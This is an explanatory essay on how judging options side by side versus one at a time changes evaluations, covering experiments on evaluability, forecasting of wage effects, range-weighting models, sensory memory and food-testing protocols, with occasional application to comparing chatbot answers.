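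The word study did not replicate. When Anvari and colleagues repeated it, people who compared the lists did not consistently overestimate the effect of more words. However, these participants copied and pasted the words, whereas the students in the original study read them. Copying 25 words is more tedious than copying 10, whatever the words mean, and that could have obscured the result. The original effect was also fairly small, at about 0.7 points on a nine-point scale, so a replication could easily have missed it.

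Even so, the failure matters a good deal, because the word study was the one in which people reported how they felt after doing something, while the poem study used only imagined sales. The replication therefore gives solid support to the claim that people rate imagined outcomes differently in the two modes, but much less to the claim that joint evaluation misleads people about real experiences. The chocolate study is better evidence for that second claim, but Anvari and colleagues did not repeat it.

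### Can ratings from different groups be compared?

A more basic objection to all of these experiments is that researchers can't assume ratings from separate groups mean the same thing. In *How to show that 9 > 221* (1999), Birnbaum asked some people to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and asked others to rate 221. On average, 9 got the higher rating. Birnbaum's explanation was that each number brings its own context to mind, so people compare 9 with other single-digit numbers, among which it is large, and 221 with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small.

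This effect could have produced the flat part of the separate curve. A student who reads that 80 people have bought her poems may think of friends who sold none, while a student who reads about 240 buyers may think of published poets. Both might circle 7 even if one was happier than the other.

The famous example is a poor one because its result depends on the rating scale. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, found the same result as Birnbaum when they used his scale, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. More than half of the people who saw the number 9 rated it 9, apparently because they thought they should compare it with the numbers on the scale. When participants used an unnumbered slider instead, 221 was rated higher, at 3.79 to 2.61, and it was also rated higher on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

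Birnbaum's warning still holds, however. Leong and colleagues, still using the slider, found that people rated 9 as larger than 009, and −2 as larger than 2. The leading zeros presumably make people think of three-digit numbers, and the minus sign makes them think of numbers below zero. Everyone knows that 2 is larger than −2, so the reversal must come from the context each number brings to mind.

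Context can also hide a real difference. In some research, separate ratings had failed to show that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Leong and colleagues cite McGraw and others (2010), who argued that the difference was hidden because people judge a possible loss only against other losses. By the same reasoning, similar ratings for 80 and 240 sales could hide different feelings.

The grade study is a partial answer, because separate groups gave ratings that matched the joint ones. But Birnbaum could reply that every student brings the same context to a grade, but not to poem sales. A better answer is that context may change the feeling itself. The size of a number is fixed, so someone who rates −2 above 2 has used the scale inconsistently. However, a student poet who compares her 80 sales with her friends' sales may really be as happy as her rating suggests. Ratings alone can't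 distinguish a change in feeling from a change in how people use the scale.

Sher and McKenzie (2014), whose argument Leong and colleagues summarise, point out that people who rate options jointly get information from the set about what is normal. A student who sees 0, 80, 160 and 240 may reasonably conclude that 80 is a modest number. A student who sees only 80 lacks that information, so the first student's lower rating need not be irrational. It would still be a poor prediction of how someone without the information would feel, but the instructions in the poem study did not specify that the person experiencing the outcome would be unaware of the other outcomes. Hsee and Zhang avoided this problem in the chocolate study by telling choosers that the recipients would know of only one combination.

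### Forecasts tested against what people did

Researchers can avoid much of Birnbaum's problem by measuring behaviour. For *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy*, Imas, Jung and colleagues (2022) paid 911 online workers to find pictures of exotic flowers and submit links to them. Each worker had up to an hour and could submit up to 30 links. Some earned 2 cents per link and others 10 cents, and neither group knew about the other rate.

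Another 1,194 people tried the task briefly and then forecast how many links the workers had submitted on average. One group forecast the output at both rates. Two other groups each forecast the output at one rate, without knowing that there was a second.

Forecasters who saw both rates expected the higher one to produce 8.4 more links per worker. Forecasts from the two groups who saw only one rate differed by 1.9 links. The true difference was 2.6. Imas and colleagues also express these differences as percentages of one standard deviation (about 12 links), a measure of how much individual workers varied. The difference was 68.4% of a standard deviation for forecasters who saw both rates, 15.0% for those who saw only one and 20.8% in the actual results.

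Two more experiments used different tasks. In one, 300 workers spent five minutes moving on-screen sliders to target positions and earned 1, 5 or 10 cents for every ten sliders. In the other, 1,961 workers spent ten minutes pressing the "a" and "b" keys in turn, earning a point for each pair. For every 100 points, either the worker or the Red Cross received 1 cent or 10 cents.

| Task and change in payment | Joint forecast | Separate forecast | Actual change |
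|---|---|---|---|
| Flower links, 2 to 10 cents | +8.4 | +1.9 | +2.6 |
| Sliders, 1 to 5 cents | +8.9 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Sliders, 5 to 10 cents | +10.4 | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Typing points, 1 to 10 cents for the worker | +263 | +53 | −48 |
| Typing points, 1 to 10 cents for charity | +149 | −81 | −70 |

The separate forecast was closer to the truth in every row. These wage rises are differences of degree, since even the lowest rate is better than nothing, so the results match what Hsee and Zhang's theory predicts. Because a link or a slider is the same unit for everyone, the gap is hard to attribute to different uses of a rating scale.

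The separate forecasts better predicted the effect of a raise, but the joint forecasts were slightly closer to the amount of work people did. Workers submitted 13.3 links at 2 cents and 15.8 at 10 cents. Forecasters who saw one rate expected 18.9 and 20.8, while those who saw both expected 14.2 and 22.7. On average, the joint forecasts missed by 3.9 links and the separate ones by 5.3. The slider task gave a similar result.

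Separate forecasters sometimes overestimated the change too. In the paper's regressions, they overshot by about 5 sliders across the full range of wages and by 101 typing points when the worker received the money. Joint forecasters overshot by 20 sliders and 311 points. In tasks like these, people apparently expect pay to matter more than it does, and comparing the rates makes the error several times larger.

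These tasks are weak evidence that separate forecasts are generally better. Higher pay made no detectable difference to output in four of the five rows, and its effect was modest even in the flower task, so a method that always predicts little change would look accurate here. Separate answers varied just as little in the bird study, despite a hundredfold difference, so separate forecasts might also miss a large effect. A better test would use a task with a large true effect, which none of these had.

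The overestimates cost managers money. Imas and colleagues asked 108 people to act as managers in the slider task and choose which wage group to hire from. For each slider the group completed on average, a manager earned 30 cents minus the wage. The 1-cent group would have earned them the most, $12.76, because its workers did as much as the others. Only 14 managers chose that group, while 60 chose the 5-cent group and 34 the 10-cent group, and the average profit was $10.41. The 5-cent group would have been the most profitable if the joint forecasts had been right, so most managers chose sensibly given what people in their position tend to believe.

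The managers knew that the workers had seen only one wage, and the students who chose chocolates for others knew that the recipients saw only one option. People in both groups still made the mistake, which suggests that a warning may be a weak remedy. Asking each forecaster about only one option removes the comparison, but it requires more forecasters.

Academic forecasts may have the same flaw. The typing task came from a study by DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in which experts predicted how workers would respond to a long list of incentives. The experts expected a tenfold increase in the charity payment to add 103 points, much as the joint forecasters did here. Imas and colleagues suggest that behavioural scientists may have judged poorly in some studies because surveys nearly always show them all the treatments at once.

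Imas and colleagues don't recommend separate forecasts for every purpose. If workers know about other wages, their behaviour will depend on the comparison, and a joint forecast may predict it better. Joint forecasts may also be better at ranking options, even if they exaggerate the distances between them. The experiments don't show why joint and separate forecasts differ. The paper lists distinction bias as one possible mechanism. Another is a contrast effect, in which a striking difference between two wages leads people to expect an equally striking one in output. People may also apply different standards for what counts as a big raise when they forecast jointly and separately. The study was released as a working paper, without peer review, and a catalogue of economics research still listed no journal version in early 2026.

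### What happens to the comparison afterwards

The students who chose their own chocolate had seen both sizes a few minutes before they ate, so they could have remembered the other size. But the size they got made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it. The comparison seems to weaken once the experience begins.

People expect to be happier with the best of several mediocre options than with the worst of several excellent ones, because they expect the comparison to affect the experience. In *Consuming experience*, Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) found evidence across five experiments that people overestimate this effect. Their explanation is that comparing takes attention, and an absorbing experience leaves less of it available. In a related conference abstract, *Consuming Experiences Shift Standards through Attentional Collapse*, Morewedge and colleagues point out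 that people judge even the weight of a mug against some standard, which may be another mug they have just lifted. On this view, the rejected option is one possible standard, and people stop using it when the experience demands enough attention.

If attention is the reason, a rejected option should matter more when the chosen one is dull, a condition that the two curves don't include. Someone half-listening to music while doing the accounts has time to wonder about the other loudspeakers, unlike someone engrossed in a concert recording.

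Buechel, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *More Intense Experiences, Less Intense Forecasts*, propose that people make a similar error with probabilities, expecting the odds of an outcome to affect how they feel about it more than the odds really do. They suggest this happens because winning a gamble, for example, is usually a more intense experience than imagining the win. On this account, the error comes from the difference between imagining and experiencing, whatever the mode of evaluation. The word study is slightly at odds with this, because students who only imagined a single task gave much the same ratings as those who did it. But reading a list of words is hardly intense, so both explanations could be right in different situations.

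People can also start comparing again long after a choice. Hsee and Zhang imagine a man who can't afford to fix the muffler on his old Dodge and feels awful when his neighbour buys a navigation system for a new Jaguar. They use such moments to explain why rising wealth has not made later generations happier than earlier ones, even though people nearly always prefer more money and richer people are somewhat happier than poorer people at any one time. They argue that people compare incomes when they choose and occasionally when they look at their neighbours, but seldom compare themselves with people who lived decades ago. They add this to older explanations, such as that people get used to being richer and want more. Survey trends alone can't easily separate these explanations, because each predicts that extra money will have less effect than people expected.

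## How does placing two things together change what is noticed and weighed?

Evaluability explains why an attribute that is hard to judge alone gains weight in a comparison. But most pairs of options differ in many ways, and people don't notice every difference or weigh them equally. Two chatbot answers about a dripping tap may differ in length, tone, layout, the number of steps, and whether they mention turning off the water. How much each feature of one answer matters to a judge depends partly on what the other answer contains.

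### Differences that line up

Suppose one answer has five steps and the other has nine, and only the five-step answer includes a warning to turn off the water before starting. The number of steps is an alignable difference, because both answers have a value on the same dimension. The warning is a nonalignable difference, because nothing in the other answer corresponds to it.

The term "alignable differences" comes from research on how people judge similarity. On one influential account, people match up the parts of two things and then notice how the matched parts differ. Those are the alignable differences. This account implies that similar things should have more of them than dissimilar things. For example, it is easier to say how two televisions differ than how a television differs from a teapot. Experiments in which people listed the differences between pairs of words support this prediction.

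Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, connected this research with the study of decisions. Markman and Medin (1995) found that people choosing between options tend to focus on information that corresponds across them. Similarly, in experiments on brands that enter a market late, people remembered a later brand's differences from the first brand better when those differences were alignable. They also mentioned alignable differences more often while forming a judgment.

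Alignment therefore enlarges some differences and shrinks others. A judge who sees both answers about the tap will easily notice that one has more steps, but may give little thought to the warning to turn off the water. A reader who sees only the five-step answer can't compare the number of steps, but can still see that turning off the water is good advice. If the better answer is better mostly because it includes things the other lacks altogether, a side-by-side test could understate how much better it is.

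This conclusion goes further than the experiments, which mainly measured what people attended to and remembered, not how large the overall gap seemed. In 2004, Estes and Hasson also challenged the claim that alignable differences are more noticeable, although other psychologists have since interpreted their results differently. A tester worried about this problem could ask every judge to rate how safe each answer is, which would turn the missing warning into a low score on a shared dimension.

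### When each option becomes the other's standard

In a contrast effect, the judgment of one thing shifts away from another thing seen with it or before it. For example, Hsee and Leclerc found that good products lose appeal side by side. According to Chicago Booth, they also found that products people consider worse than average look better together than alone. People who see two poor cameras compare them less with the average camera and more with each other, so they may notice what each does well. Hsee advises a company with two new cameras to launch them separately if they are better than average and together if they are worse.

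These results don't show what happens to the gap between two products, because Hsee and Leclerc used products of comparable overall quality. But a simple model of their explanation predicts that the gap will grow when people see them together. Suppose the average product scores 5, and people judge a product by subtracting a standard from its score. The standard is 5 when they see one product, and halfway between 5 and the other product's score when they see two.

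| Scores of the two options | Impressions when seen alone | Impressions when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | +3 and +2 | +2 and +0.5 |
| 3 and 2 | −2 and −3 | −0.5 and −2 |

The good products lose appeal and the poor ones gain it, as Hsee and Leclerc found. In both pairs, the gap grows from 1 to 1.5 because people compare the better option with a weaker one and the weaker option with a stronger one. If people ignored the average and compared the options only with each other, the gap would double from 1 to 2.

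An older study of faces (Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman, 1987) found the opposite. People rated an unattractive face as more attractive when it appeared next to an attractive one, while the attractive face's rating didn't change, so the gap shrank. Psychologists call this shift towards the neighbouring item assimilation. When the attractive faces came first instead, people rated the unattractive face as even less attractive. People may react to faces differently from products or written answers, but the study shows that putting two things side by side doesn't always make them seem more different.

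### How a third item affects the other two

Judges in a long test often see an outstanding item among several ordinary ones. Zellner, Allen and colleagues (2006), in *Hedonic Contrast and Condensation*, studied this with fruit juices diluted until they tasted roughly neutral. People who had just drunk good full-strength juices gave the diluted ones lower ratings than people who had not. In a second experiment, people tasted the diluted juices in pairs and rated how much they preferred one to the other. Those who had first tasted pairs of full-strength juices reported weaker preferences.

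Zellner and colleagues call this weakening of preferences "condensation" and compare it to hearing, in which a loud sound makes soft sounds seem softer and harder to tell apart. By analogy, an excellent answer early in a session could make two mediocre answers look more alike and so weaken a judge's preference between them.

A bad item can have the opposite effect. In *Increased hedonic differences despite increases in hedonic range*, Zellner, Jones and colleagues showed people paintings they disliked before a set of test paintings. The disliked paintings raised the ratings of the test paintings and strengthened people's preferences between them. Forsythe, Zellner and colleagues, in *Attractiveness difference magnitude affected by context, range, and categorization*, found both effects with pictures of unattractive and moderately attractive faces. The direction of the effect apparently depends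 on whether the surrounding items are better or worse than the ones being judged.

It also matters whether people think the items belong to the same category. In *Categorization reduces the effect of context on hedonic preference*, Zellner, Mattingly and Parker told some participants that the better-liked items and the test items came from different categories. These participants' preferences between the test items weakened less than other participants' did. Someone who sees restaurant meals and packed lunches as different kinds of food can presumably still tell a good sandwich from a poor one after dining out.

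In all these studies, the context items came before the test items, so people relied partly on memory. The results may not carry over to a screen that shows three options at once.

### Does a wider range make an attribute count for more or less?

In economics, Kőszegi and Szeidl's *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013) proposes that people notice an attribute more, and give it more weight, when the options differ more on it. In one of its examples, taken from earlier research, people comparing California with the Midwest think mostly about the weather and too little about the many other things that make a life satisfying, on which the two regions are similar.

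The model starts from the value that each attribute of an option has for the person. If these values are u₁, u₂ and so on, the option is really worth u₁ + u₂ + …. But people choose the option with the highest weighted total:

V = g(Δ₁)·u₁ + g(Δ₂)·u₂ + …

Here Δ₁ is the range of the first attribute, or the highest value any option offers on it minus the lowest. The function g turns a range into a weight, and it increases with the range.

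Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, use the same formula with the opposite assumption. They write the weight as w(Δ) and assume that it falls as the range grows, because a fixed difference looks smaller next to a larger one. A $5,000 difference in salary seems large when every job on offer pays between $108,000 and $113,000, but not when the jobs pay between $68,000 and $153,000. They also assume that w(Δ) × Δ rises with the range, so a larger difference never counts for less in total than a smaller one. One weight function they suggest is

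w(Δ) = (1 − ρ) + ρ/(Δ + ξ)

where ρ is at least 0 and below 1, and ξ is a positive number. If ρ is 0, every attribute has the same weight. As ρ approaches 1 and ξ approaches 0, people care only about what percentage of the range a difference covers.

Suppose one answer is 6 points better in style and the other is 2 points better in accuracy, where points measure value to the user. With only two options, each attribute's range is the difference between the two answers on that attribute. Without weighting, the style advantage counts 3 times as much as the accuracy advantage. If each attribute's weight equals its range, which is consistent with focusing, the advantages become 6 × 6 = 36 and 2 × 2 = 4, so style counts 9 times as much. If the weight is one over the square root of the range, which is consistent with relative thinking, the advantages become 2.45 and 1.41, so style counts only 1.7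 times as much.

The same answer wins each time. In a supplement to his work on these models, Somerville (2022) proves that this always happens when two options differ on two attributes and the weights make larger differences count for more in total. Range weighting can then change how far ahead the winner seems, but not which option wins.

The winner can change when the answers differ on more attributes. In the next table, one answer is still 6 points better in style, but the other is better on one, two or three other attributes. Each cell gives the weighted total for style, then the weighted total for the other answer's advantages.

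| The other answer's advantages | Unweighted | Weight = range | Weight = 1/√range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 2 points | 6 to 2 | 36 to 4 | 2.45 to 1.41 |
| Two of 2.5 points | 6 to 5 | 36 to 12.5 | 2.45 to 3.16 |
| Three of 2.5 points | 6 to 7.5 | 36 to 18.75 | 2.45 to 4.74 |

In the bottom row, the stylish answer is worse overall, but a judge who focuses on wide ranges would still choose it. Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias toward concentration, because it favours an option with one large advantage over one with several small ones. Relative thinking produces the opposite bias. In the middle row, it leads the judge to choose the answer with two small advantages, although the stylish one is better overall.

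These predictions depend on how the researcher counts attributes. Dividing style into tone, layout and wording could turn one 6-point advantage into three 2-point advantages. Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledge that the list of attributes has to come from outside their theory. They suggest fixed rules for some settings, such as treating price and quality as separate attributes in studies of markets, but no rule is as obvious for a paragraph of text.

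Both models treat the unweighted total as the person's real benefit. Kőszegi and Szeidl argue that someone who has moved to California rarely thinks about Midwestern weather, so the comparison that shaped the choice no longer affects how they feel. This resembles distinction bias, but it suggests that people should judge a single option without distortion, because every range is then zero and all attributes have equal weight. The evaluability experiments cast doubt on this, since people who saw only one option often ignored an attribute they cared about.

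### Experiments on range

Some evidence for focusing comes from people's predictions about their own lives. Kőszegi and Szeidl cite a study by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) at a university that assigned students to dormitories at random. First-year students expected their happiness to depend heavily on features that varied a lot between dormitories, such as location, and not on features that varied little, such as social life. Older students' reported happiness did not follow that pattern.

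A stronger test is to change the range and see what people choose. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) let participants buy either a cheaper or a better version of an ordinary product, such as 100 or 300 chocolate truffles, or buy neither. Participants received $20, and about one in five won another $80 and could have one of their decisions carried out for real.

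The test works best when the better version costs more than it is worth to the participant. Suppose it is worth $50 and costs $60, while the cheaper version is worth $25 and costs $28. The participant should buy neither, even if the price of the better version rises to $80. But the higher price widens the range of prices, so a relative thinker gives price less weight. If each weight is one over the square root of the range, the cheaper version's weighted benefit stays at 3.54 while its weighted cost falls from 3.61 to 3.13, so the participant now buys it. Focusing predicts that the price rise would instead draw more attention to price and discourage buying.

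Somerville found that price increases that widened the range led to more purchases, as relative thinking predicts. He estimates that the average participant would pay about 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option is added.

Other experiments support focusing. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Carlson and Wengström (2021) added options that increased the largest difference on an existing option's strongest attribute, and people then chose that option more often. The effect was smaller when people saw numbers instead of graphs, or had to wait before answering. This suggests that some of the focusing comes from quick impressions that people can correct.

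Bushong and colleagues suggested that both theories could be right, because people may think relatively when they have only a few attributes to consider but concentrate on the attributes with the widest ranges when there are too many to follow. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues tested this in *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (2025) with about 1,600 people recruited online. Each participant ranked four work contracts. Two stayed the same throughout, one paying £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images and the other £2.70 for 12. The other two widened either the range of pay (£0.10 to £4.80) or the range of work (1 to 20 images).

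In the more complex version, each contract also required translating numbers into letters and waiting to click a button. In a later experiment, Bondi and colleagues returned to the simple contracts but offered a bonus to participants who ranked them within 30 seconds. The table shows the percentage who preferred the £2.20 contract to the £2.70 one.

| Version | Wide range of pay | Wide range of work |
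|---|---|---|
| Simple contracts | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Complex contracts | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Simple contracts, time pressure | 49.6% | 59.1% |

Focusing predicts lower figures in the pay column, because a wide range of pay should draw people towards the better-paid contract. This happened with the complex contracts and under time pressure. With the simple contracts and no time pressure, the range made no detectable difference. Bushong and colleagues had found a relative-thinking effect of about 10 percentage points with a similar design, so their suggestion about simple choices was not supported here. The evidence that time pressure caused the change is weaker (p = 0.08) than the evidence about complexity (p = 0.01).

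Bondi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and others (2022) that tested the bias toward concentration. Participants could commit to extra work spread over several days in return for a single bonus. The bias made them willing to accept 22.4% more work than standard theories of how people value future rewards could explain. The bonus was easy to see, while the costs were small and scattered, much like an answer with one impressive feature and several small faults.

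The range of values can't be the only thing that matters. Adding an inferior option, or decoy, can make people more likely to choose whichever original option it most resembles. Relative thinking attributes this to the decoy's effect on the ranges. But when Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added a second decoy whose values lay within the existing ranges, the share of people who chose the option the first decoy favoured fell significantly. Neither range-based theory predicts this change.

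None of these experiments asked people to judge written answers. If the results of Bondi and colleagues carry over, annotators who compare long answers under time pressure are more likely to focus than to think relatively. One conspicuous advantage could then outweigh several smaller ones that are worth more together.

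## What is lost when a product is compared with a memory?

Participants in the range experiments saw every option on one screen. A shopper who looks at televisions in two different shops has to compare the second picture with her memory of the first. That memory may be too vague for her to notice a small difference. It may also have changed, making the difference seem larger or smaller than it is.

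### A fading trace and a lasting label

Nathaniel Durlach and Louis Braida proposed in 1969 that people who compare two sounds draw on two kinds of memory, a trace and a label. *Auditory Pattern Memory* (Sorkin, 1987) explains the theory and extends it to tunes. The trace is a close copy of the sensation, and it gets noisier over time. The label records where the sound stood among the others in the situation, such as "fairly loud for this set". Labels don't fade, but they are coarse, and they get coarser when the sounds cover a wider range. *Intensity perception. XIII. Perceptual anchor model of context-coding* (Braida, Lim and colleagues, 1984) presents a later version of the theory that describes how listeners place a sound relative to its context. This model predicts that people tell sounds apart more easily near the ends of the range, which is called an "edge effect".

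Listeners can use both memories at once, and the less noisy one has more influence. If T is the variance of the noise in the trace and L is the variance of the noise in the label, the noise in the comparison has variance

N = 1 / (1/T + 1/L)

A listener's ability to tell two sounds apart depends on the difference between them divided by the square root of N. Since T grows with the delay and L doesn't, N rises quickly at first and then levels off at L. Sorkin's full formula adds a term for noise in hearing itself, which he treats as negligible in his task.

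Some invented numbers show how this affects small and large differences. Suppose T is 1 for every second of delay, L is 4, the noise follows a bell curve, and listeners pick whichever sound seems louder. The table shows how often they would be right.

| Delay between the sounds | Sounds 1 unit apart | Sounds 4 units apart |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second | 93% | 100% |
| 2 seconds | 81% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 72% | 99% |
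| So long that the trace is useless | 69% | 98% |

The delay barely affects success on the large difference, but it removes more than half of the listeners' advantage over guessing on the small one. A wider range of sounds would lower success further, mainly once the trace had gone. With the trace gone, raising L to 16 would reduce success on the small difference from 69% to 60%. After half a second, it would reduce it only from 93% to 92%.

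Noise pulls votes towards an even split, so a quick comparison could produce a more lopsided result than a slow one even if nobody exaggerated the difference.

Sorkin tested the theory by playing listeners two sequences of high and low tones and asking whether the patterns were the same. When the sequences had the same rhythm, listeners could compare the traces directly, and their accuracy fell as the gap between the sequences grew. The length of the gap made no difference when the rhythms differed and listeners had to work out each pattern before comparing them, as the theory predicts for labels. Each experiment had only three listeners, which is common in hearing research but leaves open how much other people would vary.

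In a newer experiment, reported in *Short‐Term Nociceptive Memory*, Frot, Perchet and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people pairs of brief electrical pulses on the thumb and asked whether the second was stronger, weaker or the same. Participants were right 69% of the time with painless pulses and 57% with painful ones, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They were more accurate when the pulses were 3 or 8 seconds apart than when they were 13 or 18 seconds apart. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.3 percentage points per extra second for painless pulses and 0.4 for painful ones, a drop of roughly 4 to 6 points between 3 and 18 seconds. This drop is modest, but the experiment used two strengths that every participant could easily tell apart. The theory predicts a larger drop for strengths that are closer together.

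How long a sensory memory lasts depends on the sense. According to *Bimodal Presentation Speeds up Auditory Processing and Slows Down Visual Processing*, the sensory memory of an image decays after a few hundred milliseconds, while studies of hearing often estimate 2 to 5 seconds. *A dynamic neural resource model bridges sensory and working memory* similarly reports that recall of displays of several objects worsens steeply over the first few hundred milliseconds and then levels off. Barker and Weaver (1983) state their conclusion about taste and smell in their title, *Rapid, permanent, loss of memory for absolute intensity of taste and smell*.

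A delay doesn't always matter, however. In a control experiment in *Testing multi-scale processing in the auditory system*, the time between two sounds had no detectable effect on how well people told them apart. This is consistent with the theory, because a longer wait would have had little effect on their performance if they were already relying on labels or if most of the noise arose while they were hearing the sounds.

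### Switching between sounds

Audio engineers design tests around these limits. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BS.1116 sets out a procedure for judging small faults in audio systems, such as those that compression adds to music. A listener has three versions of a short excerpt, usually 10 to 25 seconds long. One is labelled as the original. The other two are unlabelled, and one of them is also the original. The listener switches between the versions at will and grades both unlabelled ones. The recommendation calls for near-instant switching because longer-term memory for sound is unreliable. Someone who has to stop the music and swap cables will have lost most of their short-term memory of the first version before the second starts.

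The hidden original shows whether a listener is hearing faults that aren't there. But fast switching reveals real differences that are unrelated to quality. If one amplifier is slightly louder than another, listeners may hear the extra volume as a fuller sound, so testers need to match their volumes first.

Some audio enthusiasts object that a few seconds of switching between systems can't show what one is like to live with. They are right about some faults. A crackle that occurs once an hour is unlikely to fall within a 20-second excerpt, and a bright treble that sounds exciting at first may become tiring by the end of an opera. The listener can notice either problem without a second system, so a weak memory of the alternative doesn't matter. People can also learn from long listening which passages expose a weakness.

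Enthusiasts have a weaker case if they claim that weeks at home make people more sensitive to a small difference they can't hear when switching. At home, listeners have only a label to compare with, and they usually know which equipment is playing. A better test would let people listen for as long as they like, ask them to identify the passage where they hear the fault, and then have them switch between the two systems on that passage without knowing which is which. Passing would show that the difference is audible, but not that it matters over an evening. A listener who assumes that it does may be showing distinction bias.

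### Tasting together and one at a time

Nobody can taste two foods at once, so even in a side-by-side test, with the samples on the table together, the taster compares one mouthful with the memory of another. The main advantage of a side-by-side test is that she can go back and taste again. In a sequential monadic test, which many companies use, she receives one sample, rates it, and then receives the next.

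The second kind of test is a separate evaluation only for the first sample. Ipsos' *Understanding the Order Effects in Sequential Monadic Product Tests* (2017) points out that people may judge the first product against whatever they last used at home, and the second against the first. Researchers usually rotate the order so that each product comes first equally often. This stops the order from favouring one product in the overall average, but the average then mixes two kinds of judgment.

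The time between samples also varies. In *The Influence of Adding Spices to Reduced Sugar Foods on Overall Liking*, participants tasted three versions of tea, oatmeal and apple crisp one at a time. In one study they tasted the versions a week apart, and the paper treats their ratings as a sign of "absolute liking". In the other they tasted them in a single session, and the paper treats the ratings as "relative liking".

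Colyar and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity Comparison of Sequential Monadic and Side-by-Side Presentation Protocols*, tested the two procedures on five shop brands each of orange juice, frankfurters, canned chilli, potato crisps and apple sauce, chosen to cover a broad range of quality. The same panellists rated the brands by one procedure and, three weeks later, by the other, without knowing that the brands were the same.

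For three of the foods, both procedures put the brands in the same order of overall liking, and for the other two the differences in order were not statistically significant. Across the five foods, with five brands each, the procedures agreed on 44 of the 50 pairs of brands. The side-by-side tests were usually more sensitive, so a company could detect the same difference with fewer panellists, but they were less sensitive when tasting several samples tired the panellists' senses.

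Less noise in the ratings could produce the greater sensitivity without widening the rated gap between the products, so the sensitivity alone isn't evidence of exaggeration. The procedures also differed in the order of rating. In the side-by-side tests, panellists rated all five brands on one characteristic before moving to the next, whereas in the other tests they finished with one brand before seeing another.

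Gutiérrez-Salomón, Gámbaro and Angulo (2014), in *Influence of Sample Presentation Protocol on the Results of Consumer Tests*, found no advantage for either one-at-a-time or side-by-side tasting. One group of 54 consumers tasted five peach jams one at a time, while another 54 ranked and rated them together. Two more groups of 54 did the same with four Uruguayan cheeses. Overall liking didn't depend on the procedure, and both procedures separated the products equally well. The procedure did affect which words people ticked on a list of descriptions and how many of those words distinguished the samples, but the overall map of similarities between products was much the same.

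These results differ from the preference reversals in the earlier experiments. One likely reason is that most people have eaten a lot of jam and can tell how much they like a spoonful without comparing it with another. The number of entries in a music dictionary is harder to judge on its own.

Rating the strength of a single flavour is harder, and the procedure does matter for this task. Ishii, Chang and O'Mahony (2007), in *A comparison of serial monadic and attribute-by-attribute protocols for simple descriptive analysis*, trained novices until their ratings of every attribute followed the correct order of physical strength. The novices learned to do this sooner when they compared all the products on one attribute at a time than when they rated one product at a time. They later succeeded at rating one product at a time, apparently because they had learned enough examples of weak and strong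 flavours to use as standards.

The advantage reversed with experienced judges. In *A comparison of serial monadic and attribute-by-attribute descriptive analysis protocols* (Ishii, Stampanoni and O'Mahony, 2008), judges who had already memorised three levels of intensity for each attribute of a lemon drink reached the correct order sooner when they rated one product at a time. In Hsee's experiments, a sentence giving the usual range of a figure could replace a comparison. For flavours, replacing the comparison seems to require practice with real examples.

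### From the test site to the kitchen

Home tests lengthen the delay, but they also change how people consume the product. People at a test site typically taste small portions at a fixed hour among strangers, while at home they eat what they want, when they want it, often with other food. *Central Location Test vs. Home Use Test* (Boutrolle et al., 2007) compared the two settings using fermented milk drinks, salted crackers and sparkling waters. People generally gave higher ratings at home. The difference in ratings between products was consistent across the two settings for some types of product but not others, so no single correction would turn a test-site result into a home result.

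Waiting longer between products, and so relying more on memory, can remove an error as well as information. *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings* reports a study of almond drinks and ramen in which all the participants were Korean women. The order of the samples affected their ratings at the test site but not at home. The paper's explanation is that samples in one session are close enough together for one to influence the next, through contrast or tired senses. Ratings of a given product were also more consistent at home, whatever other products the participants evaluated.

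*An ESN-funded study finds an advantage of home testing*, the European Sensory Network's summary of an analysis it funded, reports no more noise in home tests than in laboratory tests, despite the variation in people's kitchens. Most of the tests covered foods such as yoghurt and cake. Noise generally rose with the number of products in a test.

Testing a single sample at home makes it harder for a company to learn how to improve a product. *Consumer Testing a Guide to Product Development* warns that someone who receives only one sample can't be expected to realise that she would like it better with a smoother texture or a stronger scent. A second sample would at least let her experience such a change. Her explanations may also mislead the company. When food is too bitter, for example, people rarely say so and are much more likely to call it too sour or too strong.

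With some products, researchers can't choose the method. If the effect of a hair treatment lasts for weeks, they can't test a rival product on the same head that afternoon, so they give each product to a different group.

### Pepsi, New Coke and the rest of the can

The best-known example of a short test that supposedly misled a company is New Coke. In 1975 Pepsi began the Pepsi Challenge, a campaign in which people sipped two unmarked colas and said which they preferred. More people chose Pepsi, and Coca-Cola's own tests also worried the company. It developed a sweeter formula, tried it on nearly 200,000 people, and found that it beat both Pepsi and the existing Coke. Coca-Cola replaced the old formula in April 1985 but brought it back in July after many complaints.

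Malcolm Gladwell popularised one explanation in *Blink* (2005). Pepsi is sweeter than Coke, and a sweet drink makes a good impression in a sip but can become cloying over a whole can. Gladwell quotes Carol Dollard, who had worked on new products for Pepsi, as saying she had often seen central-site tests and home tests give opposite results. If that happened with New Coke, Coca-Cola accurately measured how much people liked the first mouthful but used the result to predict how much they would like a whole can.

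The explanation is plausible but poorly documented. Dollard's account is testimony from an experienced practitioner, not a published comparison with samples and scores for these colas. Testing the explanation would require an experiment in which people chose between unmarked colas after a sip, and again after drinking each at home for several weeks.

Even a clear result from that experiment wouldn't show that comparison was to blame, because people in a sip test drink less than they would at home and also have a second cola to compare. Someone may like a sip of a sweet cola more than a full can even when there is no other cola to compare it with. Separating the two effects would require four groups, with people either sipping or drinking a full can, and trying either one cola or two.

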